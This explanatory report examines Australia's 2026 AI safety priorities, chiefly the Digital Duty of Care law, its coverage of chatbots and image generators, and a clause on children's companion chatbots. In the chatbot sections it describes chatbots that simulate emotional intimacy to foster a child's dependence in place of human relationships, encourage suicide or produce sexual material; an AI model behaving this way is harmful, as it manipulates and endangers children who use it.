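# Australia's AI safety priorities of July 2026: duty of care, privacy, work, consumer law and automated decisions

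## What did Australia announce in July 2026, and how did it get there?

On 20 July 2026, six Australian federal ministers issued a joint media release, *AI Consumer safety priorities*, setting out five areas in which the government undertook to protect people from risks from artificial intelligence. The five areas are a digital duty of care (a legal duty on those responsible for an online service to prevent harm, not just remove harmful items after complaints), privacy law reform, the safety of AI at work, consumer protection, and a framework for automated decisions in federal agencies.

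Australia has no single statute that governs AI across the economy, and the ministers did not propose one in July. They divided the work among existing bodies of law and put a minister in charge of each part. Little of the work was new. The ministers wrote that the priorities "leverage and accelerate ongoing efforts", and the Australian Government had already committed to a duty of care in November 2024, when Michelle Rowland, now Attorney-General, was Minister for Communications.

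### Five priorities, five verbs

A media release has no legal force. The ministers used a different verb for each priority, and the table lists each verb with the state of the work on 6 December 2026. "Draft" means that the government has published the text of a proposed law for comment. "Intention" means that it has stated an aim but has not published a draft.

| Priority | Lead minister | Verb | Status on 6 December 2026 |
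|---|---|---|---|
| Digital duty of care | Minister for Communications (Anika Wells) | "Legislate" | Passed: Parliament agreed to the bill on 25 November 2026 |
| Privacy | Attorney-General (Michelle Rowland) | "Consulting" | Draft: published 31 August 2026, open for comment until 18 September |
| AI safety at work | Minister for Employment and Workplace Relations (Amanda Rishworth) | "Pursue" | Intention: an agreed topic for a forum on AI and work since July 2026 or earlier |
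| Consumer protection | Assistant Minister for Productivity, Competition, Charities and Treasury (Andrew Leigh) | "Examine" | Intention: options under examination since July 2026 |
| Automated decisions in federal agencies | Attorney-General (Michelle Rowland) | "Develop" | Intention: framework in development, on the government's account of 1 April 2026 |

Only "legislate" commits the government to a finished product, an Act whose existence anyone can check. Parliament passed the Online Safety Amendment (Digital Duty of Care) Bill 2026 four months after the release (So, 2026, *Parliament passes Digital Duty of Care legislation*). The duty was never meant for AI companies alone, so the ministers' phrase about putting "the onus on AI companies" is a little misleading. The Australian Government's issues paper of May 2026, *A Digital Duty of Care for Australia*, had already described a framework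 for providers of online services to Australians in general.

The release committed the government only to consulting on privacy reform. Six weeks later, Rowland published a consultation paper and draft legislation, which she announced in the Attorney-General's Department's *Modernising Australia's privacy laws for the digital age* (2026). The bill is the "second tranche" of privacy reform, following a first set of changes that Parliament passed in 2024. Its text is still provisional. *Privacy Reform* (2026), the department's consultation page, says the government will consider the bill further after hearing comments.

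The commitment on work is looser. The ministers said they would "pursue" AI safety in the workplace as one of five agreed priority areas of the Artificial Intelligence Workplace and Employment Forum, a tripartite body of government, employers and unions. The forum's five areas are separate from the government's five priorities. The government promised only to put workplace AI safety on the forum's agenda. The talks could lead to new safety regulations or to a guidance document, and either would fit the wording.

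"Examine options" is a weaker commitment still, because the government could examine its options, leave the law unchanged and have kept its word. The ministers gave two examples, surveillance pricing (setting a person's price using data about that person) and agentic commerce (buying and selling in which an AI agent searches, chooses or pays on someone's behalf). Federal, state and territory consumer ministers met on 30 July, ten days after the release. In its account of the meeting, the Australian Government pointed to a ban on unfair trading practices that starts on 1 July 2027. The ban covers subscription traps and drip pricing, where a seller adds fees step by step during a purchase. It changes consumer law, but these practices are different from surveillance pricing.

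The promise to "develop" a framework for automated decisions is firmer than a promise to "examine" one, though the two verbs sound about equally vague. In its reply of 1 April 2026 to a Senate inquiry on AI, the Australian Government (2026) described the planned framework as legislative. It also tied the work to two recommendations, both of which it has accepted, from the royal commission into Robodebt, a scheme that used automated calculations to raise unlawful debts against welfare recipients. A law on automated decisions is therefore an established commitment, even though the July release does not use the word "legislate" for it. The government has not given a date for the law.

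One rule on automated decisions was already law before the July announcement. It comes from the 2024 privacy reforms and takes effect on 10 December 2026. From that date, the Privacy Act, the 1988 federal law on personal information, requires the organisations it covers to explain in their privacy policies how they use personal information in substantially automated decisions that affect people's rights or interests.

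The ministers added that the five priorities "are not exhaustive of the Government's safety agenda". They also mentioned criminal offences for sharing sexually explicit deepfakes without consent, a planned ban on "nudify" apps, and the AI Safety Institute, a federal body that tests advanced AI systems and advises government. In November the government proposed an AI safety regulator, which was not on the July list. The word "consumer" in the title is loose, because the priorities also cover people who are not acting as consumers, such as an employee whose shifts an algorithm allocates or a pensioner whose payment a computer stops.

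### How Australia makes such rules

Australia's constitution lists the subjects on which the federal Parliament may make laws and leaves most other matters to the six states. Communications is on the list, so the federal Parliament can regulate online services by itself. It did so in the Online Safety Act, the 2021 law on harmful online material that the duty of care legislation amends.

Other priorities also involve state and territory governments. Each state and territory has its own workplace safety law, most of them based on a shared model that Safe Work Australia, a federal body, maintains. The Australian Consumer Law is one national text, but federal, state and territory ministers oversee it together. Leigh chaired their meeting in November 2025, according to Treasury's *Consumer Affairs Ministers renew commitment to protecting consumers* (2025). A federal minister who wants to change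 consumer or workplace safety law therefore has to persuade ministers in other governments, which may partly explain why the verbs for those two priorities are so cautious.

The duty of care bill, which moved quickly, illustrates the fixed series of stages a federal law passes through. After the May issues paper, the government published an exposure draft, a draft bill released for comment before it goes to Parliament. The department took comments on the Australian Government's *Online Safety Amendment (Digital Duty of Care) Bill 2026* (2026) from 8 to 22 September.

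A minister then introduces the bill in either the House of Representatives or the Senate, a step called the "first reading". Members debate the principle of the bill at the second reading, may then amend its details, and take the final vote at the third. The other house repeats the process, and both must agree on the same text. Either house can also send the bill to a committee, which takes evidence and reports. A committee tabled its report on the duty of care bill on 20 November, according to Information Age's *Digital Duty of Care could cost Big Tech billions* (2026), and the bill passed five days later with amendments that the government had negotiated with the Greens, a minor party.

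The *Online Safety Amendment (Broadening Adult Cyber Abuse Protections) Bill 2026* (Parliament of Australia, 2026) would lower the threshold at which the eSafety Commissioner, the online safety regulator, considers abuse aimed at adults. Senator Fatima Payman introduced it on 3 March 2026, and Parliament lists it as still before the Senate. Many bills get no further than introduction, particularly those the government does not sponsor.

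A bill that both houses have passed becomes an Act when the Governor-General, the King's representative, approves it, a step called Royal Assent. Even then, the Act may not apply to anyone until a later commencement date. The Parliament of Australia's *Online Safety Amendment (Social Media Minimum Age) Act 2024* (2024) received assent on 10 December 2024 and commenced the next day. In the September draft of the duty of care bill, the Australian Government's *Online Safety Amendment (Digital Duty of Care) Bill 2026* (2026), the duty was to start twelve months after assent. Companies therefore may not have to comply with a law as soon as Parliament passes it, though press reports tend to conflate the two.

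Acts also leave many details to legislative instruments, which are rules that a minister or regulator makes under powers an Act gives them, without a new bill. These instruments can matter as much as the Act to a company working out what it has to do. For example, according to Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology regulation, the Minister for Communications made rules on 25 March 2026 that narrowed the range of services the social media age limit covers, and they took effect the next day.

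Enforcement is spread about in the same way as the laws:

- The eSafety Commissioner enforces the Online Safety Act.
- The Office of the Australian Information Commissioner oversees the Privacy Act.
- The Australian Competition and Consumer Commission enforces the Australian Consumer Law, alongside state and territory agencies.
- State and territory inspectorates handle most workplace safety.
- The Therapeutic Goods Administration, the medicines and devices regulator, covers AI in medical software.

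For serious breaches, several of these bodies can ask a court to impose a civil penalty, which is a fine without a criminal conviction. Acts often express these fines in "penalty units", each worth a set dollar amount. No single regulator of this kind oversees decisions by federal agencies. A person who objects to an agency's decision can go to a tribunal, a court or the Commonwealth Ombudsman, depending on the decision. The AI Safety Institute does not take on this role, since the government stated in its April reply that the institute "will not be a regulator".

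The government is deliberately spreading this work across agencies. On 7 July 2026, two weeks before the release, Andrew Charlton, the assistant minister responsible for the digital economy, said in a Sydney speech that the government would pursue AI safety through every relevant agency and regulator. He named consumer law, therapeutic goods, workplace safety and online safety, according to MLex's *AI safety not the brake on opportunity but the enabler* (2026).

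### From mandatory guardrails to existing laws

Australia previously relied for some years on voluntary guidance and on laws that do not mention AI. The law firm Baker McKenzie traces the guidance through the AI Ethics Principles of 2019, the Voluntary AI Safety Standard of 2024 and the Guidance for AI Adoption of 2025.

In September 2024 the government, with Ed Husic as industry minister, went further and sought comment on mandatory, AI-specific "guardrails" that would bind organisations developing or deploying AI in high-risk settings. The consultation paper did not change the law or commit the government to changing it.

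The Senate had also set up a Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence in March 2024. The first recommendation in the committee's final report that November was a dedicated, economy-wide law for high-risk uses of AI. For a short period, the minister in charge and the committee were both leaning towards new AI legislation.

The government released the National AI Plan, its federal AI strategy, on 2 December 2025, by which time Tim Ayres had replaced Husic as industry minister. The plan's three goals are to capture the economic opportunity, spread the benefits and keep Australians safe. The government chose to pursue the third goal through existing legislation. Crivellaro, in *National AI plan must move fast to protect Australians*, reported that Labor, the governing party, had rejected the standalone AI legislation that Husic had pushed for. In place of the guardrails, the government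 promised to monitor AI, "respond to challenges as they arise" and establish the AI Safety Institute in 2026. Nicholas Davis of the University of Technology Sydney welcomed the direction but told Crivellaro that the task now was to act on the commitments, above all on privacy reform.

On 1 April 2026, about sixteen months after the committee's final report, the Australian Government tabled its reply. It answered the recommendations in seven thematic groups, so it never explicitly accepted or rejected the proposal for an economy-wide law. But it made its position clear by writing that established laws would "remain the foundation" for dealing with AI risks. It listed privacy, administrative law, online safety, corporations law, intellectual property, workplace law, competition and consumer protection, and anti-discrimination law.

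Little of the July announcement was new policy. In its April reply, the government had already restated its commitment to a digital duty of care, reported the Attorney-General's work on a modernised Privacy Act, promised to continue talks with employers and unions about AI at work, and described the framework for automated decisions. The exception is consumer protection. Consumer law appears in the reply only as one of the existing laws that apply to AI, and the reply does not mention surveillance pricing or AI agents that shop. Those two topics are probably the newest part of the July list, and the release uses its most tentative verb for them.

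### The Prime Minister's speech and the Office of AI

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made a larger announcement between the reply and the release. In his speech *AI in Australia's interests*, given at the University of Sydney on 15 July 2026, he said the government would create a set of "Australian Standards for AI", mainly covering infrastructure and creative work. The government had published expectations for large AI data centres in March, and Albanese proposed to turn them into a single mandatory framework. Operators would have to underwrite new power supply, pay the full cost of connecting to the grid and put at least as much energy into it as they take out. He also promised that no company should train AI on Australian books, music, art or news unless the artist has control, including over the price.

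None of this was law in July, or even a draft law. Albanese said he would seek agreement from state and territory leaders in August at National Cabinet, where they meet the Prime Minister, and aim to bring a bill to Parliament early in 2027. He needed the states because rules on data centres' location, power and water use involve what he called the "overlapping powers" of every level of government.

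The only measure that took effect on the day was the creation of an Office of AI, which Albanese established inside his own department, the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet. On its *Office of AI* page, the department says the office's job is to coordinate federal agencies to design and legislate the new standards, and to bring together ministers' AI work across government. The department mentions no power to investigate or penalise companies.

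Albanese presented the office as a change in approach. He said the government's response had until then been "issue-by-issue, sector by sector" because AI touches every portfolio. Baker McKenzie saw a marked shift from the National AI Plan, in which the government preferred voluntary guidance and targeted amendments. That reading seems right for data centres and AI training, where the government had relied on expectations and now wants one compulsory national framework.

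It is harder to apply to consumer safety. In the release that accompanied the speech, the Prime Minister of Australia's *AI in Australia's interests*, the government said its AI consumer safety priorities would follow "in coming weeks". It released them five days later, organised by issue, with a different area of law for each and four ministers to lead them. Ayres and Charlton, the ministers the Office of AI works with most closely, put their names to the July release, but neither leads any of the five priorities. The release does not mention the office. For consumers, the change in July was a common list of work already scattered across departments, with a named minister for each item. The legal method was still that of the National AI Plan.

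On 20 August 2026, both houses of Parliament appointed a Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence to review, among many other things, whether existing laws are adequate. Its report is due on 30 November.

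## What does the digital duty of care require, and of whom?

The digital duty of care requires operators of online services to keep the online environment safe for people in Australia. The maximum penalty was A$109.2 million when the government introduced the bill in October 2026, according to Telecompaper's *Australia introduces Digital Duty of Care bill for online platforms*. Taylor (2026), in *Digital duty of care laws*, reported that individuals could also gain a right to sue.

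The text changed several times between the exposure draft of 8 September and the final vote on 25 November. The government introduced a revised bill in October, the House of Representatives amended it, and the deal with the Greens brought further changes. The September draft gives the most detail on the design. Later accounts suggest that its structure survived, but a rule known only from that draft may have changed before the final vote. The section numbers did change, so section 26A covers risk assessments in the September draft but lists matters for a company to weigh, including privacy and cost, in the bill that the Senate committee examined in November.

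### The model it replaces

Most regulation under the Online Safety Act of 2021 starts after harmful material has appeared. If someone bullies a child online, the child or a parent first complains to the service. If the material is still up 48 hours later, the eSafety Commissioner can order its removal. The Australian Government's September draft cuts the wait to 24 hours. It also lets the Commissioner act without that complaint if the service has no working complaints system, if complaining could cause further harm, or if someone reposts material that was the subject of a removal notice in the previous six months. The procedure still deals with one post at a time, and it does not require anyone to examine why the service showed that post to so many people.

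The Act has two other layers. The first is industry codes and standards. Industry associations write codes for their own kind of service, and the Commissioner registers them or writes a standard where a code falls short. These rules are enforceable, and some require companies to take preventive steps. Dundas Lawyers describe a Federal Court case in which the Commissioner alleges that the messaging company Telegram failed to meet obligations to detect, deter and disrupt pro-terror material. The second layer, the Basic Online Safety Expectations, is much weaker. The Commissioner can make a company report on how it meets the expectations but cannot penalise it for falling short.

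Delia Rickard, a former deputy chair of the consumer regulator, led the independent statutory review of the Act. The Australian Government acknowledged that the duty of care was a key recommendation of the review when it first committed to the idea in *New duty of care obligations on platforms will keep Australians safer online*. Under the duty, services would have to take reasonable steps to prevent foreseeable harms. The review's main argument, which a committee repeated in the Parliament of Australia's *Complementary and alternate approaches to online safety*, was that a list of banned items goes out of date, while a general duty can deal with "technologies and harms not yet dreamed of". The review named recommender systems and generative AI among the things that shape a person's experience online.

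Rickard also argued that an Australian duty similar to the broad safety obligations the United Kingdom and the European Union already impose on platforms would make compliance simpler and cheaper for companies that operate in several countries. The Office of Impact Analysis' *Digital Duty of Care Model for Online Safety* records this argument, along with Rickard's view that requirements should rise with a service's reach and risk. The government published its response to the review on 14 April 2026 and its issues paper in May.

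The new regime replaces the existing codes, standards and expectations, according to Mallesons' *Digital duty of care* (2026), a law firm's summary of the September draft. Under the draft, the repeal takes effect on the same day as the duty, so the codes bind companies until then. The duty sets a goal instead of listing what a company must do, as a code does. A small company that used to work through a code may therefore find the new law harder to follow, at least until the Commissioner has written a lot of guidance. The draft allows the Commissioner to publish guidelines, but the section on guidelines doesn't make following them a defence.

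### Who is responsible, and for which services

The central rule of the September draft is that a person responsible for an online service must ensure "a safe online environment", so far as that is reasonably practicable. Nearly everything else in the draft defines part of this rule or adds to it.

"Person" includes a company, as it usually does in Australian statutes. Someone is responsible for a service if they provide it or are in a position to exercise day-to-day control over it. So if a start-up offers an app under its own name and a contractor runs it, both may owe the duty, and neither is excused just because the other is also responsible.

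The list of services includes social media, messaging, online games, websites, hosting companies, search engines and app stores. It also covers businesses that make, supply, maintain or install equipment for use with certain online services, which could include a phone manufacturer or a firm that sets up home routers.

The draft sets no minimum size for services, so a hobby forum with 200 members starts out under the same duty as a global platform. The Minister for Communications can exempt a service or class of services that poses little risk to Australian users or has minimal use in Australia, but must seek the Commissioner's advice first. An exemption can be partial, for example from the requirement to conduct risk assessments. This provides some of the proportionality that Rickard wanted, but only if the minister uses the power.

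### How AI services come in

The last item on the September list is specific to AI. It covers services that let users both generate material with AI and share it through another listed service, such as social media or a website. An image generator with a button for posting pictures to social media plainly qualifies.

It is less clear whether the item covers a chatbot whose users only read the replies. The definition leaves unclear whether copying an answer and pasting it somewhere else counts as sharing. Almost any chatbot allows this, so if it counts, the item covers nearly every generative AI product on the market. Many chatbots fall outside the item if the service itself has to provide a means of sharing.

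A chatbot that people use through a website can also come under the duty as a "designated internet service", even if nobody shares its output. This broad category in the 2021 Act covers most websites and apps that give people access to material online and are not social media or messaging services. The Commissioner's existing standard for the category already imposes obligations on some generative AI services. On this reading, the separate AI item serves mainly to remove doubt and to cover tools that fit no other category.

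The available information on the later versions also suggests that chatbots are covered. Telecompaper's October report described the bill as covering AI chatbots, and its article after the vote, *Australia passes Digital Duty of Care legislation for online platforms*, named chatbot providers among those with duties. Neither mentions sharing. The new law also has a clause on emotional dependence, which would achieve very little if private conversations with a chatbot were outside the law. A consumer chatbot is therefore very probably covered even when its output stays on the user's screen. However, news summaries are weaker evidence than statutory text, and a court could still read the sharing condition narrowly if Parliament kept it.

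It is less clear whether the duty applies to a developer that only supplies models to other businesses. Suppose a retailer puts a shopping assistant on its website, using a model from a separate AI company. The retailer provides the service and is responsible for it. The September draft has no category for the model's developer, so the developer's position depends on whether it is "in a position to exercise day-to-day control". A developer that runs the model on its own servers, and can change the safety settings overnight for every business using it, has a fair amount of control over what the assistant produces, but none over the website, the shoppers' ages or the instructions the retailer gives the model. The developer might also be providing an online service in its own right, with the retailer as its user. Both arguments for covering the developer are plausible, but the draft seems to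 put the duty first on whoever deals with the public.

The draft's idea of a responsible person fits open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters for anyone to download, even less well. Once someone copies the model to a home computer, there is no online service in the ordinary sense, and the developer cannot control how the model is used. Anyone who downloads the model and turns it into a public website is responsible. A site that distributes models can also owe a duty, because it is a website or a host. Publishing the weights seems to fall outside the duty, unless the developer also runs the service through which people obtain or use the model.

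The draft targets one kind of AI tool through app stores and search engines. If an app or website is designed predominantly to generate fake nude images, or people predominantly use it for that, the Commissioner can order an app store to remove the app and a search engine to remove links to it. The recipient normally has 24 hours to comply. This power is separate from the duty of care and is useful when the maker is overseas and ignores Australian regulators. It would not affect a copy of the software already running on someone's own computer.

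### What counts as a safe online environment

The September draft defines "safe online environment" in three parts. The first protects everyone in Australia from seriously harmful material and conduct. The second protects children from a wider range of material and conduct, and from harms caused by a service's design. The third applies only to social media services, which must prevent certain design features from operating for children under 16.

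The list of seriously harmful material and conduct includes child sexual abuse material, grooming, threats of rape or death, and harassment intended to cause serious harm. It also includes support for terrorist organisations and encouragement of suicide, self-harm, extreme violence, cruelty to animals and illicit drug use. Deepfake nudes and revenge pornography do not appear by name in the September list, but both are in the November bill, according to The Point's *What is the Digital Duty of Care, and will it work?* (2026).

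One item with especially broad implications for AI classes material as seriously harmful if it "provides instruction for the commission of a criminal offence". Companies that build chatbots already try to stop them from explaining how to make explosives or break into a computer network, and this item brings such answers under the law as well. The wording doesn't distinguish between serious and trivial offences, so taken literally it also covers directions for painting graffiti on a train.

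Under the section on the meaning of harm, material or conduct can cause harm whether or not a user of the service engages in it or experiences it. This matters for AI because a chatbot is not a "user", but its messages still count if they urge someone towards self-harm. Harm to the subject of a fake nude image also counts, even if that person has never used the image generator. Without this section, a company could have argued that the duty concerned only what its users do to one another.

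The list for children adds pornography, encouragement of disordered eating, the promotion of hostile attitudes towards women, dangerous stunts, and bullying. It ends with an open category for anything else that could seriously harm a child. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a US think tank, objected to that category in its submission of 30 October. Johnson and Ambrose (2026) argued in *Comments to Australia’s Senate Standing Committees on Environment and Communications* that it leaves companies to judge what is suitable for children of very different ages, and that cautious companies might block useful material about mental health or sexuality. Rickard's argument for a duty that can deal with unforeseen harms also supports an open category, which makes the law flexible but hard to predict.

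The government narrowed the lists after September. The draft allowed the minister to add to either list by legislative instrument. The Point reports that the government removed this power after a public backlash, so Parliament must now pass an amendment to add anything. The revised bill also introduced "excluded material", which services have no obligation to suppress. It includes journalism, academic research, films and television, material connected with court proceedings, and public health or harm reduction information. A chatbot's advice on using drugs more safely might qualify as harm reduction information, but the boundary between harm reduction and encouraging drug use will be difficult to apply to a chatbot because it writes a new answer each time.

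Some critics thought the definition too narrow. Commenting on the September draft, the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2026) saw little to suggest that the duty would in practice reach risks to elections, media freedom or fundamental rights. Those risks are central to the EU's Digital Services Act. This seems an accurate description of the draft, which is about harmful content, conduct and product design. A chatbot that gives voters the wrong polling date or a hiring tool that treats applicants unfairly would not obviously breach the duty.

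### Product design and user controls

The September draft names five design features and defines each one by what the service can do:

- A recommender feature selects material using information linked to a person's account and displays it to that person.
- An endless-feed feature shows a feed with no end, or one that refills when the person reaches the bottom, after a time or in response to their input.
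- A feedback feature tells people how many others have viewed their posts, engaged with them or asked for notifications about them.
- A time-limited feature shows material that disappears within a set period after posting.
- A logged-in feature reserves an endless-feed, feedback or time-limited feature for people who are using an account.

The draft treats all five as having "negative behavioural impacts". The Commissioner does not have to prove that endless scrolling harmed a particular child, or children in general, before the rule for social media applies. Johnson and Ambrose complain that there is very little research on the harm specific features do. That may be true, and it helps explain why the government wrote the conclusion into the law instead of leaving it to be argued case by case.

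The rule is less strict for services other than social media. A game or a chatbot may have an endless feed, but the company has to protect children from harms associated with it. The list of five design features is also not complete, because the draft introduces it with the word "includes". A chatbot's memory of past conversations could also be a design feature, as could ending every reply with a question. The law firm Lander & Rogers recommends considering the bill alongside the draft children's privacy code and the proposed changes to the Privacy Act. A recommender system, for example, depends on account data and could be subject to all three.

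The duty gives adults choices instead of the prohibition that applies to young children. The minister can require particular services to offer "user empowerment tools", which let people manage how design features work for them, such as what a feed recommends. In the September draft, this part of the duty requires nothing until the minister makes an instrument specifying the tools and the services. Smalley (2026), in *Australia passes tough legislation requiring big tech to preempt foreseeable harms*, reported that under the passed law people will be able to opt out of algorithmic feeds and will have to prove their age to view pornography.

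Some witnesses before the earlier parliamentary committee asked for measures including severe limits on the extraction of personal data and a ban on algorithmic manipulation. The September draft requires far less for adults. A company may still design a feed to hold an adult's attention for hours, provided that the feed does not expose people to seriously harmful material and includes any controls the minister requires.

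### Written risk assessments

Under the September draft, a provider must assess in writing the risk of harm its service poses in Australia. It must identify all reasonably foreseeable risks, the content and design features that create them, and the people they may affect. It must then estimate how likely and how severe each risk is, and record what it has done or plans to do in response.

The provider also has to record how effective it expects each measure to be, and the basis for that expectation. This is probably the most demanding part. An AI company that says its model refuses requests for illegal material needs grounds for believing so, such as the results of tests in which people tried to get around the refusals. The Commissioner can also prescribe the standards, benchmarks or metrics that an assessment has to use.

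An assessment is due at least once a year and before any change that could introduce new or additional risks. Smalley's account of the passed law also includes annual written assessments. For a social media company, such a change might be a new type of feed. AI companies change their products more often and less visibly. A replacement model, a longer memory or a new ability to search the web can alter a chatbot's behaviour in ways its developer did not intend. On a strict reading, each of these would need an assessment before release, so a company that updates its model every few weeks would be assessing risk almost continuously.

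Providers have to keep their assessments for at least six years and give one to the Commissioner within 30 days of a request. The section doesn't require them to publish anything. If a company later claims that nobody could have foreseen a harm, the Commissioner can use its assessments to check what it knew and when.

### The exception for private communications

The September draft requires no action on lawful private communications "solely between consenting adults". For example, a messaging service does not have to intervene when two consenting adults exchange explicit messages in private.

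The exception does not apply if one of the people is a child or has not consented, or if the communication is unlawful. A service that cannot read its users' messages may not know whether any of these is true, which is one source of the dispute about encryption. On its face, the exception also gives chatbot providers no protection, because a private conversation between an adult and a chatbot is not between adults. This is so even for conversations that would be exempt if a human were writing the replies.

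### What is "reasonably practicable"?

Because no service can prevent all harm, the September draft requires only what is reasonably practicable, meaning what the company can reasonably do after weighing all the relevant matters. The draft lists the likelihood of the harm, its severity, what the company knows or should know, the availability and suitability of ways to reduce the risk, their cost, and their effect on privacy. Australian workplace safety law uses almost the same test, without the item on privacy. Under both tests, cost is considered only after the risk and the available ways to reduce it have been assessed, and one factor is whether the cost is "grossly disproportionate" to the risk.

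In an invented example of how the test might work, a company runs an AI image generator whose 300,000 Australian users make 12 million pictures a year. The company already blocks certain words in prompts. It checks a sample of 200,000 pictures and finds ten fake nudes of real people, or one in 20,000. At that rate, about 600 get through every year.

The *likelihood* of harm is tiny for any one picture but close to certainty over a year, so a company that considered only the rate per picture would underestimate it. The *degree of harm* is high because such a picture can affect its subject for years. On *knowledge*, the company cannot plead ignorance because it has its own sample. Never having looked would have helped it little, since the test includes what it ought reasonably to know.

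The next question is whether *suitable measures* are available, and the company has found three. It could check uploaded photographs and refuse requests to undress the people in them, which would stop 360 of the 600 pictures. It could instead buy a costly filter that examines every picture before the user sees it, which would stop 540. Or it could combine that filter with paying people to look at all 12 million pictures, which would catch perhaps 50 of the remaining 60.

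To compare cost with risk, suppose a court valued preventing one such picture at A$5,000. The draft contains no such figure, and a real court might refuse to name one.

| Step | Extra cost a year | Extra pictures stopped | Value of the harm avoided | Cost compared with value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check uploads | A$300,000 | 360 | A$1.8 million | One-sixth |
| Use the full filter instead | A$1.5 million | 180 | A$900,000 | 1.7 times |
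| Add human review | A$24 million | 50 | A$250,000 | 96 times |

The company would clearly have to adopt the upload check, which costs far less than the harm it prevents, but not human review, which costs far more. The word "grossly" matters for the full filter. An ordinary cost-benefit analysis would reject the filter, since the company would spend an extra A$1.5 million to avoid harm worth A$900,000. Under the draft's test, a cost of 1.7 times the benefit is disproportionate but probably not grossly so, and the company would have a weak case for refusing to buy the filter. This result depends heavily on the value assumed for preventing each picture. At A$500 a picture, the extra cost would be nearly 17 times the benefit, and the company would have a much stronger case.

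The last listed matter is *privacy*. An automated filter that keeps no copies intrudes on users only slightly. Human review would let strangers see every picture that 300,000 people make, which would count against it even if it were free.

It is uncertain how much of this wording became law. By the end of October, Johnson and Ambrose were describing a bill that required "appropriate action" to ensure a safe online environment, with guidance on how to decide what is appropriate. The version before the Senate committee still included privacy and cost among the matters to weigh, so the weighing exercise seems to have survived in some form. The committee devoted part of its report to the clarity of the standard. The phrase "grossly disproportionate" may not have survived, and the outcome for the full filter in the example could depend on it.

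The September draft also requires a company, separately from the weighing test, to manage its design features appropriately, conduct its risk assessments and take "effective measures as necessary" to address the findings. Failing to meet any of these requirements breaches the duty. The image company could buy the best filter available and still break the law by failing to write an assessment. The requirement for effective measures has no express limit on cost. Once the company has recorded that 600 fake nudes a year get past its controls, the Commissioner could argue that it has to act on that finding even if the remedy is expensive. The company would reply that a measure cannot be "necessary" if its cost is out of all proportion to the risk.

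## What does the new law ask of AI chatbots that children use?

The September draft listed pornography, bullying and other harms to children but did not mention chatbots. The House of Representatives added chatbots on 28 October 2026, when the government accepted an amendment from independent MP Kate Chaney. Under the amendment, companies have to protect children from chatbots that imitate a close relationship and draw them away from other people. Companies don't have to comply until the duty of care starts, and until then the main rules on companion chatbots are industry codes about explicit and dangerous content.

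### How the clause entered the bill

The MP Kate Chaney had earlier pushed for a tougher measure. Her *Push to include AI chatbots in Australia’s under-16 social media ban* (2026), a June summary of press coverage on her website, describes a campaign to extend the social media age limit to chatbots. In July, she was promoting a discussion paper with 18 recommendations on AI and pressing the government to move faster on its promised duty of care, according to her *Labor signals stronger approach to AI risks* (2026).

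On 27 October Prime Minister Albanese said that stories of people calling a chatbot their best friend should be "a huge wake up call" for every member of parliament. The House passed the amended bill the next day, with the opposition and One Nation, a right-wing populist party, voting against it. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Chatbot Emotional Intimacy Ban Bill Passes House* (2026), which summarises reporting by the Guardian, quotes the amendment. It covers a chatbot's material or conduct only if that material or conduct "simulates emotional intimacy" and "encourages or fosters a child's dependence on it", and the dependence must be "in place of human relationships".

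Some coverage made this sound like a general ban. TechRadar's *Australia government wants to ban AI chatbots that create ‘emotional intimacy’* said the bill would ban chatbots that seek intimacy with their users, and mentioned neither children nor dependence. Telecompaper's *Australia tightens digital safety rules with new AI chatbot restrictions* was closer to the text. It reported that the amendment extends the bill's definition of harmful material and conduct, and that children may still use AI chatbots.

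The Senate passed the bill on 25 November by 36 votes to 23, and the House approved the final version the same day by 97 to 43. ABC News' *Australia passes online safety law* (2026) describes the higher penalties that the Greens negotiated but does not mention any change to the chatbot clause. The clause therefore probably became law in the form the House gave it, although the text of the Act would be stronger evidence than this omission.

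### What the words cover

The clause adds an item to the list of things that are harmful to children. Companies must protect children from everything on the list so far as is reasonably practicable. That limit presumably applies to the new item too, so a single bad conversation would not automatically put a company in breach.

The open category at the end of the September list might have covered a chatbot that isolated a teenager, but the eSafety Commissioner would have had to show that serious harm was possible. Under Chaney's clause, the Commissioner has to show simulated intimacy and dependence instead, and Parliament has already decided that the combination is harmful. A court still considers the likelihood and severity of harm when it decides how much a company should have done.

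"Simulates emotional intimacy" is the vaguest part. A chatbot that declares its love or says it felt lonely while the user was at school clearly fits, and the phrase isn't limited to romance or sex. Politeness and encouragement probably don't fit. It is less clear whether the phrase covers habits that many assistants have, such as remembering a user's worries and asking about them a week later.

The word "and" narrows the clause a good deal, because it requires both intimacy and dependence. The clause would not cover a chatbot that plays a devoted friend in a story without encouraging the child to depend on it, nor would it address the problem of a student who can no longer write an essay without AI.

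"Encourages or fosters" seems to cover both direct urging and slower effects. Telecompaper describes chatbots "designed to" simulate intimacy, but those words are not in the quoted text. If the Act follows that text, a company could not avoid the rule by showing that it never meant its product to become anyone's confidant. The wording is less clear about whether a child must have become dependent. "Encourages" suggests not, since a chatbot can encourage dependence that never develops.

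The last phrase applies only if the chatbot takes the place of human relationships. That is easy to judge if a chatbot tells a child to stop seeing a friend, but much harder if the child had no friends to begin with.

The Online Safety Act defines a child as anyone under 18, and Telecompaper reported that the law as passed includes specific obligations towards under-18s. The clause therefore protects 16- and 17-year-olds, who are old enough to hold social media accounts, but not adults, even if they become attached to a chatbot.

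### The codes that apply until the duty begins

If the Act keeps the September timetable, the duty will start in late November 2027 at the earliest. Until then, the existing industry codes cover companion chatbots. On 9 September 2025 the Commissioner registered six codes meant to protect children, according to *Australian Regulator Takes Aim at Chatbots* (2025), an article from the US think tank AEI. The codes took effect on 9 March 2026.

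Julie Inman Grant, the Commissioner at the time, explained the codes by pointing to chatbots that encourage suicide or hold sexually explicit conversations. Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots Are ‘Clear Danger’ to Kids, Australian Watchdog Says* (2025) reported that the regulator called such chatbots a "clear and present danger" to children. The codes cover types of content including pornography, high-impact violence, and material that promotes self-harm or disordered eating. Broadly, a service whose chatbot can produce such material must keep it from children, and where the risk is high it must check that users are adults. Ticking a box marked "I am over 18" does not count, but a company can, for example, estimate age from a photograph of the user's face or ask for identity documents.

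A companion chatbot that never produces anything explicit or dangerous can comply with the codes and still become a child's only confidant. Chaney's clause covers that case. The codes cover a chatbot that gives a child sexual material without simulating affection, and the duty's rules on pornography will later cover it too.

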